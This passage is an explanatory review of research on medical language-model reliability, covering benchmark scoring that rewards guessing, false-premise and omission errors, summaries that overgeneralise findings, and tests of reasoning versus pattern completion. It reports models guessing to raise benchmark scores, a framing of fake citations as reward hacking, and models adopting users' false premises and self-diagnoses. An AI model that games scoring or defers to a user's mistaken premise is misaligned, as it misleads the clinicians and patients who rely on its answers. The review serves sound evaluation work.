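Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and lack the facts for the other 30. The first replies "I don't know" to those 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right. On a benchmark that counts only correct answers, the first scores 70 and the second scores 76. A doctor would be safer with the first model, because the second mixes 24 wrong answers in with its correct ones.

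Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring causes confident errors to persist, because developers choose training data and methods partly by how well the resulting model scores.

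They propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the instructions would state openly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The $pt$ terms cancel, which leaves $p > t$.

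For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the preprint gives 2, which is a misprint). If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, answering earns 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. In the example above, the model that guessed would fall from 76 points to 4, and the one that abstained would still score 70. The table gives the expected score from answering under four penalties.

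| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, adds an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would score lower on an ordinary leaderboard. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved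 every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers tested.

Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. A clinician who tells a chatbot to answer only if it is at least 75% sure can expect more abstentions, but fewer than 75% of the remaining answers may be right. SimpleQA covers general facts, so the rates may differ in medicine.

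### Objections, and what developers have changed

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole account, arguing that a language model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. On this view, rewards can change the style of what a model writes but not the need to write something. This objection seems wrong, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more probable. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini both work by predicting tokens, but on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A more modest objection still holds, because a model can learn to write "I don't know" more often without learning when to write it.

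*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points to a more serious gap, which is that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the reward for answering without separating their effects by experiment. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The later *Nature* experiment tested finished models and didn't retrain any under a new scoring rule, so hospitals can't use it to estimate how many of a model's confident errors would disappear if developers changed the scoring.

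The preprint's scheme treats all errors as equally bad, which it partly acknowledges is a problem in medicine, where a wrong dose of warfarin can do far more harm than a wrong publication date. Abstaining also has drawbacks. A doctor treating an unusual poisoning at night may find an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and clearly labelled as a guess, more useful than "I don't know".

Developers have changed some of their practices, but public scoring has changed less. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but attaches no numbers to that ranking. In its August 2025 system card for *GPT-5*, OpenAI claims significant advances in reducing hallucinations, and GPT-5-mini's abstentions are consistent with that claim. *I-CALM* (2026) cites several training methods that reward abstention directly. On SimpleQA, however, o4-mini still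 scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, and in April 2026 Kalai and colleagues still found that most popular benchmarks favour guessing. Radiology's Last Exam is an exception because it penalises overconfidence.

### When the question contains the error

The incentives above concern questions that are sound but hard. A clinician's question can also contain a mistake, such as a garbled test name copied from another hospital's letter.

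*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin et al., *Communications Medicine*, 2025) tested six models on clinical cases that each contained one invented detail. The models produced 5,400 answers under three conditions, and an answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. The average hallucination rate was 66% with ordinary settings and 44% with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations. GPT-4o did best overall, at 53% and 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most likely token every time, brought no significant improvement. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the invented details included imaginary syndromes and fabricated lab tests, and that rates under ordinary settings ranged from 50% to 82.7%.

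GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. The preprint *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs. One cautionary prompt cut the rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 had one of the lowest calibration errors on medical exam questions, so good calibration on exams doesn't protect a clinician who asks a question with a false premise.

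If GPT-5 had been unable to recognise invented terms, a single added instruction could not have removed most of the errors. It seems to assume by default that the terms a user mentions are real. Training could plausibly produce that default, since most questions in ordinary text have true premises and raters may dislike having their own premises challenged, but the experiments don't test either explanation. They also don't show whether the cautious prompt makes a model doubt real but unfamiliar terms, such as the name of a newly approved drug.

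Models can fill in missing information in much the same way. A student at Carnegie Mellon University asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini medical questions that depended on images, without providing the images. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

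The premise may also be a diagnosis the patient already believes. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, June 2026), Zuo, Wan and Wang simulated consultations based on 1,273 US licensing exam questions, with GPT-4o-mini playing the patient. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the steered version, the patient favoured a wrong answer, chosen because it was plausible and misleading, and kept stressing the findings that fitted it. The patient still mentioned the contrary findings but gave them less emphasis. After three rounds, each model tested chose among the exam question's four options.

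| Model | Standard consultation | Steered consultation | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 |

Each question had three wrong options, so if the errors had been random, a third of them would have matched the patient's belief. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, excluding o1-mini, a reasoning model the researchers ran for comparison. A steered patient also presents a less clear case, which might mislead a good doctor too. But o1-mini lost only about two points, so a model must still have been able to find the right answer in most cases.

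Warnings helped less here than they did with invented details. Telling the models to look for bias in the patient's account changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects did better, raising accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points in every model. A wrong self-diagnosis is a real disease that fits some of the findings, so a model can't dismiss it as easily as an invented syndrome.

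All seven models are old, and the weakest models' performance fell the most, so current models would probably resist better. The simulated patient was also unusually stubborn and used textbook terms, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect.

They also had o1-mini make the final diagnosis from consultations that the other models had conducted. This raised accuracy in steered cases by about 10 to 39 percentage points for five of the six models. But o1-mini reached only 72.8% on GPT-4o's consultations, compared with 85.1% when it had questioned the patient itself, probably because some of the patient's bias remained in the transcript. A clinician who wants a second opinion from another model should therefore give it the original findings and leave out the first conversation.

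## What confident answers leave out

Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than false statements. She can check a stated dose against a formulary, but she will notice a missing warning only if she already knows it belongs there. The table gives an invented example of each of the five main kinds of omission.

| What is missing | The answer given | What a careful specialist would add |
|---|---|---|
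| Another diagnosis | This sudden chest pain is a heart attack, so start a blood thinner | A torn aorta can look the same, and a blood thinner could then kill the patient |
| An exception | Give a triptan for the migraine | Not if the patient has coronary disease |
| The limits of a study | This drug prevents strokes | The trial enrolled nobody over 75, and the patient is 84 |
| A disagreement between guidelines | Order an ultrasound of this 7 mm thyroid nodule | Specialist societies disagree about imaging nodules this small |
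| A question | Start trimethoprim for the bladder infection | Does she take spironolactone? The two together can raise potassium dangerously |

### Diagnoses missing from the list

Rao, Esmail, Lee and colleagues tested 21 general-purpose models during 2025 and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. They revealed each of 29 standardised vignettes in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then adding examination findings, laboratory results and imaging. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, medical students graded the answers at each stage against the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference.

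Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given the whole case, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study. But the models failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time when given only the opening facts, as ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Μελέτη έδειξε ότι τα chatbots της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης αποτυγχάνουν* (2026) reports. The researchers explain that the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", as quoted in Futurism's *Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI*.

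This seems to contradict Brodeur and colleagues' result because the two teams measured different things. Brodeur's team checked whether o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis, which it did in 78.3% of difficult published cases. Rao's team checked whether the list was suitable for that stage of the case. If a breathless patient turns out to have pneumonia, a list of pneumonia, bronchitis and asthma passes Brodeur's test even though it omits a clot in the lung, which a doctor would want to rule out before sending her home.

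The 80% figure probably comes from a strict marking rule. Rao and colleagues also gave each model a summary score, PrIME-LLM, which HealthDay (2026) describes as the normalised area of a polygon covering five domains of clinical reasoning. If a chart has five evenly spaced spokes and a model scores $r_1$ to $r_5$ on them, each between 0 and 1, the usual formula for that area is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\,(r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1)$$

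A model that scored 0.2 on differential diagnosis and 1 on everything else would get 0.68. GPT-5 and Grok 4 got 0.78, which on this formula requires at least 0.45 for differential diagnosis. So the failure rate most likely counts a list as failed if any part of it is wrong or missing, while the summary score gives partial credit to the models' lists, which were incomplete much more often than they were useless.

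The same formula explains why the summary scores look so much worse than ordinary accuracy. A model with the same accuracy $a$ in all five domains scores $a^2$. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and squaring that gives 66% to 81%, close to the reported range of 64% to 78%. Most of the drop could therefore come from the squaring, although ΤΑ ΝΕΑ treats the lower scores as evidence of weaknesses that accuracy had concealed.

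The design also favored the models by giving each one the next batch of results even when its differential had been poor. On a ward, a doctor whose differential omits a lung clot may never order the scan that would show it, and so may miss the correct final diagnosis.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Treatment advice often depends on a qualification of only a few words. AJMC (2026) describes models that recommended a tumour marker for all patients with colorectal cancer, when the test was meant only for those with suspected spread to the ovaries or the lining of the abdomen. The mistake is easy to miss because the recommendation is correct for some patients.

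*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such gaps could hurt patients. The study rebuilt 100 real electronic consultations from Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient, so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, it listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that a good answer should include the action and 3 or less means that it should not. Potential harm counts as severe only if all three rated it so. Software then matched each model's written plan to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

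In the current version of the study, with tests from spring 2026, the best system's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% of cases and the worst system's in 24.6%. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. Nearly all the models were more reliable at recommending appropriate actions than at including every action needed. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a doctor who checks only the recommendations an answer contains will miss most of them.

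In one case, a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She has recovered, her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan was to go ahead with steroids and antihistamines beforehand, a slower drip and vital signs checked every 15 minutes. It included a warning that a second reaction could be worse. These details make the plan look careful, but it leaves out the guidance to stop the drug after a reaction this severe. GPT-5.5's plan included that guidance. It was to cancel the dose, involve her oncologist, refer her urgently to an allergist and attempt desensitisation only where intensive care is available.

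The 80% share needs some qualification. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their software was very strict and often scored an action as omitted when the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions overall concerned counselling and follow-up, which a general practitioner might add without being told. The cases were puzzling but mostly not urgent, so the proportions could differ in an emergency department. Strict scoring may have inflated the number of omissions, but it probably doesn't account for a ratio of more than four to one, because the severe category includes only actions that three physicians agreed were critical.

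Retrieval systems built for clinicians had the lowest error rates in the study. Adding a second model also helped, as long as a strong model did the final review. The study's main score was 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed another model's answer than when it reviewed its own, perhaps because models from different companies tend to omit different things.

A model's omissions can also cluster in one kind of question. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark, rates the harm from omitted content on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored no higher than 2 on ten scenarios where the first hour matters. On a question about harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour less dangerous, it averaged 3.2 over five runs, while Gemini averaged 0.2 and Opus 0. A hospital that had tested GPT-5.2 only on emergencies would have had no reason to expect its harm-reduction score.

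### What drops out of a clinical note

Omissions are easier to count when a model summarises a document, because the original shows what there was to include. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined 450 notes that a model wrote from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

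| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The 1.47% hallucination rate and the 3.45% omission rate have different denominators, so comparing them directly understates the difference. Per note, omissions were about nine times as frequent as hallucinations. Hallucinations were more likely to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem.

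The totals also depend heavily on which workflows the researchers tried. In one, the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those. That workflow produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. It also produced 47 major omissions, while an otherwise comparable experiment produced 24. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average, so the model's 3.8 omissions per note may not be unusual.

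Other studies report far higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for hallucination rates in medical summarisation, with Asgari's figure the lowest. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5% for models working alone to give advice on treating acute stroke. Definitions vary too much to compare these percentages across studies, but omissions were more common than hallucinations in both studies that counted the two separately.

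### Findings stretched beyond the study

AI summaries of research can leave out a different kind of detail, the qualifications on a finding. One trial report concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved glucose control more than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses and without an effect on body mass index. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added the word "safe", which was not in the report's conclusion.

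Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people without saying how many or which ones, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries of these abstracts that contained one, both when models were simply asked for a summary and when they were told not to introduce inaccuracies.

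| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The instruction to be accurate made four of the five models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but haven't tested that explanation. A doctor who adds "be accurate" to a request for a summary shouldn't assume that it helps. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, although most chat apps don't offer that setting.

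Human experts did better on the same material. In *NEJM Journal Watch*, specialists summarize clinical papers for other doctors, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the papers themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Summaries by other people, such as university press officers, might have compared less favorably with the papers.

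These rates count broader wording, only some of which would mislead a doctor. One flagged summary changed a finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats to a statement that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few cardiologists would treat a patient differently because of that change in tense. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying because a doctor could rely on it to prescribe the drug for years, when the trial result covered six months. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They tested the newest of the ten models in March 2025, and it is unclear whether current models still do this.

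### One recommendation where guidelines conflict

A neck scan done for another reason often reveals a thyroid nodule smaller than a centimetre. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology differ on whether the patient then needs an ultrasound, and a good answer to a doctor would include that difference.

Dean Ariel of Clalit Health Services, Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University and colleagues included this question in a test of six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, and the university announced it on 20 October 2026, according to Báo Mới's *AI y tế 'thà chữa thừa còn hơn bỏ sót'*. The researchers took 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against low-value care. For each one, they wrote ten scenarios in which the patient didn't need the test or treatment and five similar ones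 in which the patient did. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need imaging, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may. Running each of the 225 scenarios three times on all six models produced 4,050 responses. Another AI system graded them, and physicians reviewed the grades.

The models advised unnecessary care in 5.4% of the responses where they should have held back, and advised against needed care in 0.6% of the other responses. UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses* gives separate rates for the two worst topics. Each recommendation had ten scenarios where the models should have held back, so the percentages can be converted to approximate counts.

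| Topic | Hold-back responses | Unnecessary care advised |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound for small thyroid nodules | 180 | 77 (42.8%) |
| Routine ECG in low-risk adults | 180 | 51 (28.3%) |
| The other 13 recommendations | 2,340 | about 18 (0.8%) |
| All | 2,700 | about 146 (5.4%) |

Two of the 15 topics account for nearly 90% of the unnecessary advice. Ariel told The JC that the models err "primarily where we doctors ourselves hesitate". The 5.4% average therefore describes almost none of the questions a doctor might ask, because the rate is close to zero on most topics and can approach 50% on a disputed one.

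A confident answer also hides large differences between models. In the same disputed situations, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80%, Laban said in ixbt.com's *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026). Yet each model rarely changed its recommendation between runs, Ariel told the Israeli news site ynet. A doctor who repeats a question to the same chatbot will therefore usually get the same advice and may mistake that consistency for certainty, even though a different chatbot may just as consistently give a colleague the opposite advice.

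Whether these responses count as errors depends partly on the definition. The researchers used Choosing Wisely as the answer key, so a model that followed a society with a different view on small nodules would lose marks. Most of the unnecessary ECGs were for patients who reported palpitations, and many doctors would order one too. The stronger criticism is that an unqualified yes or no leaves out the disagreement. A doctor who knew about it could weigh the patient's age, family history and tolerance for worry. The test used single prompts in English, and the researchers do not yet know whether the models would refrain from recommending a test when an anxious patient insists on one.

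Specialists still disagree after the ultrasound, because American and Chinese specialists score thyroid nodules by different systems. *LLM evaluation for thyroid nodule assessment* compared the two systems and found that GPT-4o was the most accurate model, but clinicians most trusted DeepSeek-R1 combined with the Chinese system.

Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and hedge where the guidance is firm. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared models' advice on preventive care with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel. The models departed from the recommendations mainly by avoiding definite statements, and newer models did so less. More definite answers are an improvement when the panel has a clear view, but they could make advice on thyroid nodules worse.

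The Annals results also appear to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, since the Annals study found that models recommended too much care and Wu's found that they recommended too little. The most likely explanation is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. The Annals scenarios each concerned one intervention, and the models almost never advised against one that the patient needed. Wu's cases required a whole management plan, and the models left out needed actions. If so, a doctor who has read a plan could find some of the omissions by asking about specific actions, such as whether this patient needs an allergy referral, but the doctor would have to think of those actions first.

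### The question the model doesn't ask

Sometimes an answer leaves out a fact because the user never mentioned it. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 volunteers medical scenarios and had some of them consult a chatbot, such as GPT-4o or Llama 3. The volunteers often left out relevant details, according to Today Headline's *Study evaluates medical advice from AI chatbots and other sources*, and the chatbots rarely gave them better advice than ordinary websites or their own judgement.

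Doctors describe cases better than the public does, but they too can leave out details they don't realize are relevant. A dermatologist who asks about an unfamiliar heart drug may not mention that the patient takes an antifungal, because he doesn't know the two interact. A cardiologist on the telephone would ask for the full medication list. The BODHI tests described earlier showed that models seldom produce such questions unless instructed to.

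Most benchmarks can't detect this failure. Wu and colleagues added clarifying details to their cases so that each contained enough information to answer, and they gave each model one turn to reply. The Annals scenarios were also complete by design. Both sets of results therefore show how models perform after someone else has gathered the facts.

### Whether clinicians want the short answer

A busy doctor could object that she asked for a brief answer. She already knows to check potassium after starting an ACE inhibitor, and if an answer lists every precaution, she might miss the one she had forgotten.

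Good evidence supports her view. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the consultation cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the physicians left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. When they used it, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. Had they included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's. It isn't clear that longer answers would have led them to include more of the recommendations.

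An older study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, found a similar pattern. Raters used a 1-to-5 scale to score notes written by a model and by physicians. The physicians' lead was smallest on completeness (4.16 against the model's 4.00) and much larger on curation (4.76 against 4.24) and readability (4.64 against 4.00).

A short answer can still be complete. When Wu and colleagues prompted general-purpose models for complete recommendations in 200 or 500 words, the models' scores improved. The same prompts made the clinical retrieval systems worse, probably because their developers had already tuned the instructions. Asgari and colleagues compared two prompts that both demanded "ultra concise" notes. The second also asked for important negative findings, drug allergies and exact quantities, and gave a more detailed template. With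 the second prompt, major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations from four to one. The prompts differed in several ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single instruction, but it didn't require letting the model write at length.

The colorectal cancer advice would have been correct if it had added "only if you suspect peritoneal or ovarian spread". An oncologist would supply that condition herself, but a doctor working outside her own field needs to be told, and many of the questions that doctors send to OpenEvidence are about fields other than their own.

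## Testing whether an answer rests on reasoning or on a familiar pattern

A model can give a complete and correct answer simply because that answer usually follows similar text. How the model reached the answer makes no difference if the patient is typical, but it matters when a single fact makes the usual answer wrong.

A reasoned answer, as defined here, changes when decisive clinical facts change and holds when irrelevant details change. Pattern completion produces the answer that usually follows similar text, whether or not the case's decisive facts support it. Both definitions describe behaviour, so researchers can test for either without access to a model's weights. Similarly, an oral examiner can't see how a medical student arrived at "pneumonia", but she can take away the fever, add a swollen calf and ask again. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, also separate a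 medical model's reasoning behaviour from its accuracy, and found surprisingly few studies of the behaviour.

A model's answers don't establish how it reached them. A model whose training data included every version of a case could pass a test without reasoning, and a model that reasons badly could fail in the same way as one that doesn't reason. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested models on four kinds of clinical inference and found that they often failed even when they had the relevant knowledge. The paper attributes this to a deficit in the models' architecture. The results show that a model can store a fact and not apply it, but different training or instructions might correct that without a change of architecture.

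### One case in six versions

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man who uses insulin is sweating, confused and slow to answer, and his blood glucose is 2.1 mmol/L (38 mg/dL). He has low blood sugar and needs glucose at once. The table shows how changes to the case affect the expected answer.

| Change to the case | Answer expected from reasoning | Answer expected from pattern completion |
|---|---|---|
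| None | Low blood sugar; give glucose | The same |
| The reading is 7.8 mmol/L (140 mg/dL) | Not low blood sugar; look for a stroke, an infection or another cause | Low blood sugar; give glucose |
| The reading is missing | Measure it now, and give glucose if that will take time | Low blood sugar, stated as a fact |
| The options are stroke, sepsis, alcohol withdrawal and "none of the other answers" | None of the other answers | Stroke |
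| The reading is missing, and he ate a full lunch an hour ago | Low blood sugar is slightly less likely | Lunch rules out low blood sugar |
| His neighbour has just come back from Kenya | Low blood sugar; give glucose | Malaria |

A model can answer the unchanged case correctly by reasoning or by completing a familiar pattern, and the same is true of most medical exam questions. A model that always answered "low blood sugar" would also pass the version with the neighbour, but would fail when the reading is normal. A model that reacted strongly to every new detail would fail the version with the neighbour but pass the one with the normal reading. A good test therefore includes both changes that should alter the answer and changes that shouldn't.

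### Replacing the correct option

The simplest alteration changes the answer options and leaves the case as it is. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of US licensing exams. They replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models, prompted to write out their reasoning, then answered both versions.

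| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

(The paper's text assigns three of these losses to different models, but the counts in its table add up.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical problem hasn't changed. That standard seems too strict. A model that is only fairly sure of the right answer will still pick it from a list, because it seems more likely than the other options. Once that answer is removed, the model has to rule out every remaining option. Doctors would probably lose marks on the altered questions too, but none took the test, so nobody knows how many of the models'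 lost marks are due to the harder format.

The format explains less of the difference between models, since all six faced the same questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 each got 63 of the original questions right, but on the altered versions Gemini's total fell by 23 and DeepSeek-R1's by six. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two reasoning models, had the smallest losses. Training a model to reason at length before it answers probably makes it less dependent on seeing the expected option.

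The weakness persisted in 2026. In the MetaMedQA results described earlier, GPT-6 Sol scored about 21 points lower when "None of the above" was correct than on questions with an ordinary correct option. The two groups contained different questions, so this gap is only a rough measure of the weakness.

### Cases where the familiar answer is wrong

In psychology, the Einstellung effect is a fixation on a familiar method that prevents someone from finding a better one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke this effect. Some questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that makes the usual inference wrong. In one, the patient takes an anticoagulant, which usually points to a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Others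 give a laboratory value near a well-known cutoff and a reason the cutoff doesn't apply. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. On a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1's answer was to recheck the pressure, and its explanation cited cuffs that measure blood pressure on the forehead, which do not exist.

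Some of the lowest scores are weak evidence about reasoning. Three models built for medicine scored close to zero, well below chance, because their responses went off topic. The physicians might have scored higher with more time, since they had two hours for the whole test, or 72 seconds per question.

Kim and colleagues admit that cases like ruling out a brain bleed in a patient with no brain are unlikely to come up in practice. The questions about seeking more information are closer to ordinary work. In one, a patient appears unconscious, and GPT-4o didn't choose the right first step, which is to try to wake them.

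On the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong, the physicians averaged 36%, compared with 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20 questions, which implies about 52% on the rest, so the questions that were hard for the physicians were about as hard for the model as the others. This is mildly encouraging for using the two together, because each may catch errors the other makes. However, choosing questions by the physicians' errors exaggerates the gap between their two scores, and five physicians are a small sample.

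Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, avoided the oddity by using 49 common diseases. They started with simulated patients for whom the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally likely. A language model turned each record into a story told by the patient, then replaced only the findings that distinguish the two diseases, so that the rival became the right diagnosis. This produced 5,383 pairs of cases. Four physicians checked 1,500 and approved 96.1% of them.

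The main measure is the bias trap rate. If $x$ is the original case, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the original diagnosis and $f$ the model's answer, then

$$\text{bias trap rate} = \frac{\text{pairs where } f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x') = y}{\text{pairs where } f(x) = y}$$

It measures how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gave the same diagnosis after the decisive findings had changed. The table divides the altered cases into three outcomes, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates.

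| Model | Original correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched to the right one | Gave a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

Each of the four switched to the right diagnosis less than a third of the time. Trap rates were high for lung clots, which can look like anxiety, and early HIV infection, which can look like flu, so some of these errors would be dangerous.

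Chen and colleagues also conclude that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have learned the usual patterns better. The table gives little support for this. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the correct diagnosis equally often. GPT-5 has the higher trap rate because more of its wrong answers were the old diagnosis and fewer were a third disease, a difference that doesn't benefit patients.

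GPT-5 was also one of three models used to vet the pairs, and at least two had to confirm that the altered case pointed to the rival disease. GPT-5 therefore probably approved many answers that it later failed to give. If so, a doctor may learn more by asking the model whether the findings fit a particular rival diagnosis than by asking only for the diagnosis.

Scores on the original cases are low partly because the researchers chose cases in which two diagnoses are almost equally likely, so even a perfect reasoner would often miss the one that the dataset marks as correct. The altered cases should be clearer, but the researchers report no physicians' scores to confirm that.

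### How much a new fact should change a judgement

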